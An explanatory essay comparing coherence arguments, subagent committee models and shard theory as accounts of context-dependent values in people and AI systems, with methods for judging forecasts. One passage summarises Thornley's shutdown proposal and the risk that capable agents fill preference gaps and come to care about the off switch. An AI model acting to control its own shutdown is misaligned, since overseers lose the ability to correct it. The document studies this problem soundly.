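# Shard theory and subagent models as forecasts of context-dependent AI values

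## Coherent preferences, and what counts as a forecast

Shard theory and subagent models are accounts of how values fit together in an agent, whether a person or a trained AI system. Shard theory, which dates from 2022, holds that training leaves an agent with many separate learned influences on its decisions, called shards. Each shard is strongest in situations like those in which training reinforced it. Subagent models, which AI safety researchers have discussed since 2019, treat an agent as a committee whose members each have their own consistent ranking of outcomes. Both accounts allow for context dependence, where an AI system systematically and repeatably wants one thing in one situation and something else in another.

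Shard theory and subagent models both challenge an older expectation that a sufficiently capable AI will have one set of goals and pursue it everywhere. That expectation comes from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Researchers who test language models for consistent values have adopted decision theory's vocabulary.

### Preferences and utility functions

A preference relation records how an agent compares options two at a time. The basic comparison is "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the rest of the subject on this one comparison, and two properties of it matter most:

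- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The same then holds for strict preference.

Preferences with both properties are coherent, and a single utility function can represent them. A utility function gives every option a number, so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. For a finite list of options, coherent preferences always have such a function and incoherent ones never do, a standard theorem that appears in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University. One way to build the function is to score each option by counting how many options on the list it is at least as good as. Transitivity ensures that a better option never gets a lower count than a worse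 one, and completeness ensures that every pair has a verdict for the counts to match. (The encyclopedia suggests that even finite lists can have exceptions, but the example it cites needs infinitely many options.)

Only the order of the numbers matters. To cover choices between gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two conditions in the 1940s on how an agent's preferences should behave when options are mixed with probabilities. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes.

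Preferences can fail to have a utility function in two ways. The first is a cycle. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u would then need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

The other is a gap, where the agent has no preference between two options but is not indifferent either. In an example from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap. Here too no utility function fits, because equal utilities for the egg and the album would make the egg plus a dollar beat the album, and unequal utilities would mean that the person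 had a preference all along.

### Why a capable AI was expected to have one set of goals

According to coherence arguments, an agent without a utility function can be made to lose something it values. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp C to A, B to C, and A to B, and will pay ten cents for each swap. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if she keeps finding each swap worth some money, however much she has already spent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the argument's disputable assumptions.

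The computer scientist Omohundro (2009) applied this to AI in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture. Economic competitors and rival species exploit only the inconsistencies they happen to find in an agent, but a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of them. Omohundro therefore argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on the behaviour of a rational economic agent with a utility function it protects, whether its designers had started from neural networks or theorem provers.

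Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on a website about AI alignment, states the expectation in a form closer to a prediction. Strong optimization can remove any costly inconsistency that is simple enough for a human to foresee, so people should be unable to name in advance any large violation of coherence in an advanced agent. This can happen without anyone aiming at rationality, as long as the agent or its programmers treat wasted money as a problem, or the training process penalizes it.

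A further argument, about wasted effort, connects coherence to unified goals. An agent that works for an outcome on some days and against it on others cancels part of its own effort. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) compares this to two people with different destinations who keep taking turns at the wheel of one car. An agent that stops wasting effort this way makes more progress towards some outcome. On this reasoning, a more coherent agent will usually also be more goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

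The argument is weakest on how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts points out that for an agent to reform itself, it has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The pressure may exist but act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Thornley disputes the premise itself, arguing that the theorems people cite establish which preferences an expected-utility maximizer must have, but not that every other agent is liable to lose out. Cyclic preferences do expose an agent to loss. Whether gaps in preferences do is a separate dispute, which gave rise to the committee model of an agent.

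### Four things that get called incoherence

When a language model gives inconsistent answers, at least four different things may be going on, and they bear differently on the theories.

Thornley notes that an agent that sometimes picks X and sometimes Y may be indifferent between them, or may have a preferential gap and be picking arbitrarily because it has to pick something. To tell which, the experimenter has to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent's choices shift towards it. If they don't, that suggests a gap, because an indifferent agent would prefer the improved option.

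A cycle involves at least three options and a choice between each pair. Asking each question only once can easily produce a false cycle. An agent that answers three pairwise questions by tossing a coin will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Even an agent with a consistent ranking, whose answers match that ranking 90 per cent of the time, will produce a cycle in 9 per cent of triples. A count of cycles therefore means little unless it is compared with the number expected from noise alone.

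Framing sensitivity is a change of choice caused by wording, option order or setting while the outcomes stay the same. For example, a model that always picks the first of two options is entirely consistent over a hundred trials if the order stays fixed, but reversing the order flips every answer. It looks indifferent when its answers are averaged over both orders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold a somewhat similar view of people, that we construct our overall preferences when someone asks for them.

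The hard part is deciding when two outcomes are the same. A person who wants an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun has context-dependent preferences, but they are coherent because "umbrella in the rain" and "umbrella in the sun" are different outcomes, and one utility function can rank both. Context dependence conflicts with coherence only if the situation changes the agent's choice without changing anything the agent would care about under a consistent ranking.

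Run-to-run variance is how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so some of this variance comes from sampling and need not reflect a conflict of values. In 2026, researchers were measuring how run-to-run variance changes as tasks get harder.

These distinctions matter because the theories do not all predict the same failures. Coherence arguments count most strongly against cyclic preferences. The committee in John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) has incomplete preferences but no cycles. Shard theory suggests that a model's choices will change with context, and in the same way each time. Noisy answers alone are weak evidence for any of these theories.

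### Forecasts and retrodictions

A forecast is a claim published before anyone knew the relevant result, and specific enough that the result could have proved it wrong. A retrodiction is an explanation of a fact already known. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the difference matters.

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) thought it mattered a great deal whether a theory predicts facts or only explains them afterwards. He judged whole research programmes, each a core of ideas that its supporters protect by adjusting the assumptions around it. A good programme predicts novel facts that nobody had imagined or that contradicted rival programmes. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned on schedule after both men were dead. In a degenerating programme, people devise theories only to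 accommodate what they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained every failed prediction after the fact.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that predicting evidence, rather than explaining it afterward, gave a theory no special support. Keynes argued that a theory proposed in advance usually has some independent reason behind it, and that this reason strengthens the theory no matter when it was proposed. The best reply is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same evidence, but the second person's guess about the hundredth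 toss is far more credible. Pure luck would produce that person's record about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so they very probably have a method that works.

In Marc Lange's variation on the case, the tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. Having predicted them then gives almost no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern. Publishing a prediction in advance matters most when the theory is loose enough to fit many different results.

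The date a result became known therefore doesn't settle whether it supports a theory. Elie Zahar's example was the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades before Albert Einstein explained it. The drift still counted as evidence for relativity because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Worrall, in *Theory Change in Science*, asks whether a known result follows from the theory's central idea without "special assumptions that are tailored to the fact concerned". The planets' apparent backward motion passes this test for Copernicus's theory, since it follows directly from his idea that we watch them from a moving Earth. Astronomers following Ptolemy had to add extra circles to account for it.

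Another of Worrall's examples applies to shard theory. Physicists can use the light and dark bands in an experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, but they cannot then cite the same bands as evidence that light is a wave, because they only used the bands to fill in a number that the wave theory had left open. Shard theory leaves open which shards an agent has and what activates them, and a subagent model leaves open which subagents there are. If a researcher sees a model behave oddly in some setting and then posits a shard for that setting, the researcher has used the behaviour to fill in a detail that the theory left open. The behaviour is no evidence for shards in general unless the same shard also predicts something else.

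Four questions, then, for any result that supporters of a theory claim as a success:

1. Did the claim appear before the result? If not, it is at best a retrodiction, though one that follows from the theory's core without tailoring still earns some credit.
2. Was it specific enough to fail? "AI systems will have somewhat context-dependent values" could hardly have failed. "Larger models will show more cycles than smaller ones on the same questions" could. The coherence side has its own way out here. AI Impacts, following the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, notes that any behaviour whatever is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks exactly that history of actions highest. And if a model is visibly incoherent, one can always say that nobody has optimized it enough yet.
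3. Did rival views predict otherwise? Lakatos gave a programme no credit for predicting what everyone expected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. Arbital readily grants that human drives grow and shrink with the surroundings, so finding that people's preferences shift with context does not separate the two sides. Finding that the shifts persist, or fade, as AI systems grow more capable might.
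4. Did its authors say what would count against it? This was Karl Popper's demand, and it is the one to apply most gently. Lakatos remarked that a Newtonian asked to name the observation that would make him give up Newton would have been as stuck as any Marxist. But authors who do name one make the other three questions much easier to answer.

A theory can do badly on all four and still turn out to be right. Lakatos thought people should be patient with young research programmes, sometimes for decades, provided the programmes' supporters kept the record public.

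## The committee model of an agent, 2019 to 2023

A gap in an agent's preferences rules out a utility function, just as a cycle does, but it is much less clearly harmful to the agent. In August 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that gaps need not harm an agent, and that an agent with gaps behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. Four years later he retracted the claim that gaps are harmless. The dispute that followed matters for any test of AI values, because the two sides disagree about whether to expect gaps to last in a capable agent.

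### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

The agent in Wentworth's main example chooses between pizzas. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It will not swap pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

No dealer can run a money pump on this agent, because every trade it accepts takes it further from plain cheese.

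One way to describe the agent is to number the pizzas so that whenever it prefers one to another, the preferred pizza has the higher number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and pizza with both toppings 3. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom works just as well, but either numbering adds a preference between them that the agent doesn't have. Wentworth's solution amounts to making each numbering the utility function of one committee member and having the agent trade only when the members agree.

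Stated formally, the agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when

- uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every member i, and
- uⱼ(x) > uⱼ(y) for at least one member j.

The pizza case also works with two simpler members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
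| Both | 1 | 1 |

An agent holding cheese accepts any other pizza, since no member loses. If it holds pepperoni and is offered mushroom, the pepperoni member vetoes the trade because its utility would drop from 1 to 0. The mushroom member likewise vetoes a trade from mushroom to pepperoni. So with the same members and menu, the order of the offers determines which pizza an agent that starts with cheese ends up with. If it is offered pepperoni first, it takes it and then turns down mushroom, and if the order is reversed, it keeps mushroom.

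The rule cannot produce a cycle. Whenever the agent moves to something it strictly prefers, no member's utility falls and at least one member's rises, so the sum of their utilities rises. A cycle would bring the agent back to its first option with a higher sum than it started with, which is impossible.

Conversely, any transitive preferences without cycles over a finite list of options fit some committee. Its members share all the agent's preferences, and wherever the agent has a gap between two options, one member ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, so they block each other. The order dimension is the smallest number of members needed. It is two for the pizzas and can be infinite for an infinite list of options.

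This generality is mathematically convenient, but it weakens the model as a scientific theory. For every pattern of choices without cycles, there is a committee that fits it, so finding one that fits an AI system's choices is no evidence that the system has separate parts.

### Hidden states and markets

Wentworth intended the committee model mainly for agents whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent until we count "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as two different states. The traveller has no preference between these two states, because moving from one to the other would mean changing the past. Once the states are separated, the preferences have gaps but no cycles, so a committee can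 represent them.

His real-world example is a financial market, the standard case of a system that nobody can easily exploit. Yet economists have found that a market generally has no utility function of its own, because its behaviour depends on who holds the wealth. Suppose a market has two traders, Ann and Ben, and wheat and wine each cost a dollar a unit. Ann spends two thirds of her money on wheat and the rest on wine, and Ben does the opposite. If Ann has $60 and Ben has $30, together they hold 50 units of wheat and 40 of wine. If Ann has $30 and Ben has $60, they hold 40 of wheat and 50 of wine. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only those would think the market's preferences had changed. The traders would never agree to move from one distribution of wealth to the other, because whoever stood to lose would refuse.

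Hidden states make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. If an agent trades A for B, B for C and C for A, a supporter can always say that its internal state had changed by the time it got back to A. The ban on cycles is testable only if researchers say beforehand which states count as the same.

### Whether the members are real

The nearest thing to a forecast in *Why Subagents?* is a bet about people. Wentworth imagined a future AI that could scan the wiring of a whole human brain and work out what the person wants, and he asked whether it would find one optimizer with one utility function or several optimizers with different utility functions, negotiating with one another. He thought neither picture was complete but bet that the second was much closer. The bet could be wrong, but settling it would take a full brain scan and an AI able to interpret it. He made no comparable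 bet about neural networks.

Some readers objected that incomplete preferences are weak evidence of inner agents. Someone who can't choose between two job offers may lack information or time to think, rather than have two inner agents that want different jobs. Psychologists who describe parts of the mind usually mean parts that do something, whereas Wentworth's proof concerns only which choices an agent makes.

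Wentworth answered with the conjecture that evolution would more easily improve minds that really are committees. A mind built from subagents with vetoes stays free of cycles however evolution rearranges them, while in most other designs a random change is likely to introduce some waste. The same reasoning might apply to the training of neural networks, but it concerns which designs are easy to reach, and checking it would require looking inside a network.

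### Subsystems that bid for control

Kaj Sotala (2019) had already presented a psychological version of the model in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, which draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation to describe a person as many interacting parts. In the *Sequence introduction*, Sotala calls the idea of a person as a single agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that usually works but sometimes fails to hide the details underneath. Sotala defines subagents more loosely than Wentworth does. He allows that a subagent may be only a set of beliefs that a person draws on at one moment and not at another, so it need not rank outcomes consistently.

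Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* adds a mechanism by borrowing a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Different brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. A strong bid leads the basal ganglia to suppress competing systems, which strengthens the leading bid, until one action wins. In Sotala's example, a diner in Jurassic Park is eating peacefully, so the hunger system wins and the basal ganglia suppress the threat system. When two velociraptors burst through the window, the threat system's bid rises sharply, the basal ganglia suppress the hunger system instead, and the diner runs.

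Experience changes how much each subagent's bid counts. Someone who checks their phone whenever they are bored has often found something interesting there, and each reward has strengthened the habit. They may believe that letting their mind wander would be better and still reach for the phone, because the subagent that holds this belief is not yet strong enough to win. Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as disagreement between subagents.

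Some subagents have more influence because they exist to prevent something terrible from happening again. Sotala calls these protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy. In one example, a boy called Eric learns that disagreeing with people is dangerous, and a protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Eric's behavior can look irrational from outside even if every part of it avoids something that once harmed him.

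Bidding and unanimity are different ways of running a committee, and they need not produce the same behaviour. If each subsystem always gave the same action the same strength of support, adding up the bids would amount to a utility function, and Sotala thinks that weighted bidding does approximate an expected-utility calculation. But the weights change with the situation, as they did for the diner. Other ways of combining wishes can even create cycles out of consistent members. Suppose three subsystems vote by majority and rank their options like this:

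- work, rest, exercise
- rest, exercise, work
- exercise, work, rest

A committee of three that decides by majority vote can prefer work to rest, rest to exercise, and exercise to work, each by two votes to one. Wentworth's committee avoids such cycles because every member has a veto.

In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, one commenter suggested as a compromise that only a few subagents may care about a given decision and be strong enough to block it. An observer who looks only at those few will see something like a unanimous committee. This is more plausible as psychology, but the theorist has to fill in more afterwards, because the model doesn't determine in advance which subagents are strong enough to block which decisions.

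### The retraction

In June 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) credits the change to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Soares had pointed out that the 2019 model let members trade goods but not make contracts. Members who can make contracts will notice that their vetoes leave all of them worse off.

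In the new example, John Wentworth and David Lorell have to share a pizza, and either of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy; in the other, they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, an average of 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both give up these vetoes beforehand, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

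The contract also fills the gaps in their preferences. Together they now rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and one utility function can represent that ranking.

A simple promise doesn't always work. If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni is three times as likely as the other, David's average is 2.5 with the vetoes and 2.25 without them, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy makes part of the contract random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, each swap happens a quarter of the time. The net effect is that a quarter of the outcomes shift from mushroom to pepperoni, while anchovy stays as common as before. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

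The same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. A utility function can already describe an agent with no such trio, because its missing preferences behave like indifference. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent able to bind itself will keep filling in its missing preferences until it acts as a utility maximizer.

The original pizza menu of 2019 has no such trio. Pepperoni and mushroom could have the same utility, and an agent that found swapping slightly annoying would refuse both trades, just as the committee does. Exposing the gap requires another option, such as pepperoni with a little extra cheese. If both members like the extra cheese slightly, the improved pizza might score 1.1 for the pepperoni member and 0.1 for the mushroom member. The committee prefers it to ordinary pepperoni but still won't trade mushroom for it.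 This test for a gap comes from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weak points in their argument. Their two diners ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if the planning comes from outside, such as from a designer or a training process. The diners also have to agree about which offers are likely, and a promise about a trade that will never come up achieves nothing. Commenters added that contracts can be expensive to negotiate, that people with private information sometimes fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone, and that some choices can't be reversed, so John, for example, won't agree to die for David's benefit in return for a later favour.

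Even so, the retraction changed what the committee model predicts. Gaps in an agent's preferences, which in 2019 were a stable feature of an agent that nobody could exploit, became in 2023 a sign that its members had not finished bargaining.

### Whether gaps really cost anything

Thornley, who wanted to use gaps to keep AI systems under control, disagreed with the retraction. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have no preference between futures in which people shut them down at different times, so that they have no reason to try to control the off switch. That plan may fail if capable agents tend to fill their gaps.

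Thornley's first argument, in *There are no coherence theorems*, concerns a money pump that exploits preference gaps. Suppose the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album starts with the egg and a dollar, trades both for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar without ever choosing something she liked less than what she had. Wentworth's committee avoids this by refusing to trade across a gap. Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she keeps the album. If she knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, the policy never makes her act against a preference.

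The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, replied that the egg with the dollar is no longer available once she holds the album. The fact that she could once have kept it, he argued, gives her no reason to refuse the egg now. This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires. But Thornley was asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system could follow his policy whether or not philosophers accept its reasons.

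He responded to the pizza contract in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that the veto is only one way to handle a gap, and a short-sighted one. He proposed a different rule, which he called Caprice. An agent following it rejects any series of trades if another available series would leave every member at least as well off and at least one better off, and chooses freely among the rest. If it holds mushroom and can see that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy. It gets the benefit of the contract without signing one or giving up its gaps.

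An agent that can't see the later offer will sometimes miss out, but Thornley points out that it won't know this, so it has no reason to change. Only someone who can see the whole pattern, such as a designer, could correct it. Thornley also doubts that correction always helps. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, a slightly better A; the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it ends up with something worse than it could have had is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is 0.5 whatever p is, so forcing the agent to choose A every time, or B every time, wouldn't reduce it.

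Wentworth answered that Thornley's agent has to know which trades are coming. In the pizza example, an agent deciding whether to accept anchovy doesn't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replied that the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a gamble. If the later offer has a 50 per cent chance of coming, the agent compares mushroom with an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. It chooses whichever it prefers, and if it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. That seems right for an agent that understands the odds. It applies less well to an agent whose training can reward whatever does best on average across thousands of such choices, and Thornley accepts that this kind of training might make preference gaps hard to preserve.

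*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (August 2023) defends gaps in an agent's preferences with a set of theorems. The agent in these theorems rules out any currently acceptable plan that it would earlier have ranked strictly below another currently acceptable plan. Such an agent never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

If the agent's options stay the same, following this rule does not gradually force it to act as if it had no gaps. Unforeseen new options can have some of this effect, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into several groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group, it always keeps a free choice among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof of this limit does not cover problems that involve chance.

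Wentworth replied that the agent might as well have had complete preferences from the moment it settled on a plan. The article had already addressed a similar point with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. If it were put back in the same place the next day, it might walk to the water. Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because someone who wants to switch off an AI cares about what it does after it has chosen its plan. A single run can't show whether the agent's preferences are complete, so an experimenter has to repeat the choice from the same starting point. The experimenter then has to apply Thornley's test, because an indifferent mule's choices would also vary.

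By 2024 the disagreement was narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Thornley wrote that AI systems trained in the standard way might still act as utility maximizers, for reasons other than coherence arguments. He claimed that a capable agent could keep gaps in its preferences if its designers wanted them, not that ordinary training would produce them.

### What a committee would do in an experiment

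The clearest sign that an AI system works like a committee with vetoes is reluctance to trade. If the committee's members disagree about whether X or Y is better, the system will refuse Y when told it has X, and refuse X when told it has Y. It will still refuse if the offer is slightly improved. After a series of offers, what it ends up with will depend on what it had at the start and the order of the offers.

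Reluctance to trade in people would not count as a successful forecast, because behavioural economists had known for decades that people often refuse to swap things they own. They usually explain this by saying that losses hurt more than gains please. The same finding in a language model would be more interesting, though a model trained on human writing might simply be reproducing a human habit. It would be harder to explain away the result if the same few committee members accounted for refusals across many kinds of trade, including trades that nobody had used to identify the members.

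A plain question such as "Which do you prefer, X or Y?" is a poor test of the committee model because it gives the AI no existing option to keep. Without one, the unanimity rule does not determine what the AI will choose when the committee's members disagree.

If a model's choices form more cycles than noise can explain, and its internal state hasn't changed between questions, it is not a committee with vetoes. It could still be a committee that votes by majority, or a collection of Sotala's bidders whose weights shift from one question to the next. Shards are closer to those bidders than to Wentworth's committee members, because a shard need not have consistent rankings.

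The veto model also doesn't predict that rewording a question will change the answer, because the members vote according to how they rank the outcomes, and those stay the same. The exception is wording that changes what the agent thinks it already has, for instance by presenting one option as the default. Sotala doesn't attribute framing effects to conflict between subagents either. He notes that experimenters usually show the two versions of a question to different groups, and that the effect is weaker when the same people see both, because many of them notice the inconsistency and correct it.

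## How shard theory derives values that depend on the situation

According to shard theory, someone's answer can change when a question is reworded, even if the outcomes stay the same, because different wordings activate different learned influences. Neither kind of committee explains this change. Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published the main account of shard theory in September 2022. They wrote about how people come to have values and deliberately left the implications for AI to later work, so their essay contains no forecasts about AI systems. Later forecasts drew on the mechanism it describes.

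### From reward to values

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain:

1. Genes don't wire the detailed circuits of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Most of it starts out roughly random and has to learn.
2. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will experience next. This gives it a world model, an internal picture of what is around and what would happen if the person acted.
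3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Genes do wire in some simple reward circuits, which respond to things like the taste of sugar, and a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

The first assumption is the most disputed. Pope and Turner argue, for example, that genes can't attach fear directly to the idea of death, because each brain forms that idea for itself and genes can't specify in advance where it will be. Some readers objected that twin studies find many attitudes, including political ones, partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical skill seems heritable too, although evolution probably never hard-coded mathematics. Genes might affect how well a region of the brain learns without fixing what it learns. This explanation makes heritability compatible with the assumption but isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

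This derivation relies mostly on the third assumption. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), CHAI's short summary of Pope and Turner's essay of the same name, gives the example of someone whose reward circuits respond when they see a friend smile. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and the person now has the beginnings of a friendship shard.

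Pope and Turner describe how one value, a baby's liking for juice, develops from a reflex into something that guides planning. At first the baby gets a juice pouch mostly by luck. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens a simple rule: if juice is in front of you, grab it and drink.

Later the baby has a rough world model that can represent juice that is out of sight. One day the baby happens to turn around when there is a pouch behind it. It sees the pouch, and the old reflex makes it grab the pouch and drink. This time the reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing, specifically in situations where the baby's world model places juice behind it. After many such episodes the baby has a collection of rules tied to the idea of juice, wherever the juice is.

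The baby next develops crude planning. Because it has learned to predict what its own movements will do, it can acquire rules such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Its behaviour then looks like the pursuit of a goal, although nobody gave it the goal of getting juice.

Reward strengthened the baby's computations about juice, so the resulting shard is about juice, and the baby does not end up pursuing reward itself. Turner had already argued this point about AI systems trained by reinforcement, which researchers often assumed would try to maximize their reward.

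Meanwhile the baby is acquiring other shards, such as ones for playing with toys or being near friendly adults. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans, where a bid is whatever a shard does that has tended to bring about the plans it favours. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to go and get some, the juice shard will tend to bring that memory to mind. It doesn't search for new ways to get its plans chosen. All the shards share one planner, which has to settle on a single plan.

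A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult would get neither. Pope and Turner therefore expect learning to penalize such small inconsistencies until they mostly disappear. This means shard theory included some pressure towards coherence from the start.

Differences between situations can persist despite that pressure. A shard is most active in situations like those where rewards strengthened it, so the juice shard will have more influence when the baby sees a pouch than when the baby is playing a game in another room. The baby may stick to one plan in each room and still trade off juice against company differently from one room to the other.

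### Explaining what people already do

Pope and Turner used this mechanism to explain several features of human behaviour. These explanations are all retrodictions, because psychologists and philosophers had described the behaviour long before 2022.

The most convincing example concerns altruism. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the same amount of money to save a child far away. The philosopher Peter Singer made this contrast famous. According to shard theory, people learn to care for children mostly face to face, where a child's smile rewards them. Seeing a child in danger resembles those occasions much more than reading a charity's letter does, so it activates the resulting shard more strongly.

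This follows from the core of the theory with little tailoring, so by Worrall's standard it gives the theory some support. But we would expect the same bias if people evolved to help members of small groups. Comparing people with different histories could distinguish the two explanations. Shard theory implies that distance should matter less to someone whose thanks for helping others have come mostly from strangers online.

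Time inconsistency is a harder case. Many people choose $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365. Suppose each day's delay multiplies the value of money by the same factor d. Then someone prefers $505 tomorrow to $500 today if 505d > 500. For the payments a year away, the condition is 505d³⁶⁶ > 500d³⁶⁵, which reduces to the same inequality, so they should choose the same way both times.

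Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards. They admit that they have no satisfying account of why, so this retrodiction depends on an assumed difference. Shard theory better explains why some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle. Someone with a fixed ranking of sweets, health and time could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. But if seeing sweets would strengthen the sweets shard, a shopper who plans ahead has reason to stay away.

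Of shard theory's retrodictions, framing effects are the closest to later work on language models. Two wordings of a question can activate different shards and so get different answers, even if they describe the same outcomes. Pope and Turner mention that people hesitate to drink from a cup labelled "poison" even when they wrote the label themselves. Shard activation is a plausible explanation here, since everyone has learned to avoid things with that label. But for most pairs of wordings, the theory doesn't determine which shards each will activate or which way the answer will move.

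Pope and Turner also tried to explain the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue an activity because of what one has already put into it. In their account, the shards that favour the current activity are already active, which gives them an advantage over shards that favour stopping. The activity's real benefits also activate shards more strongly than the imagined benefits of an alternative.

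They reported that one condition of an experiment on pigeons seemed to contradict their explanation. They thought they might have analysed it wrongly, and that no single theory was likely to fit every result in such a large literature on bias.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, describes an experiment of this kind. On half of the trials, a pigeon gets food after 10 pecks. On the rest it needs 40, 80 or 160, but it can peck another key at any time to start a new trial. If 10 pecks have brought no food, the pigeon needs at least 30 more to finish the trial. It would need only about 22 on average, including pecks on the other key, if it started a new trial then and after every further 10 unsuccessful pecks, so a pigeon that keeps going is wasting effort. Researchers can then vary what the pigeon sees or how many pecks it has already made to find out what makes it persist.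 Most of Pope and Turner's human examples lack this kind of control.

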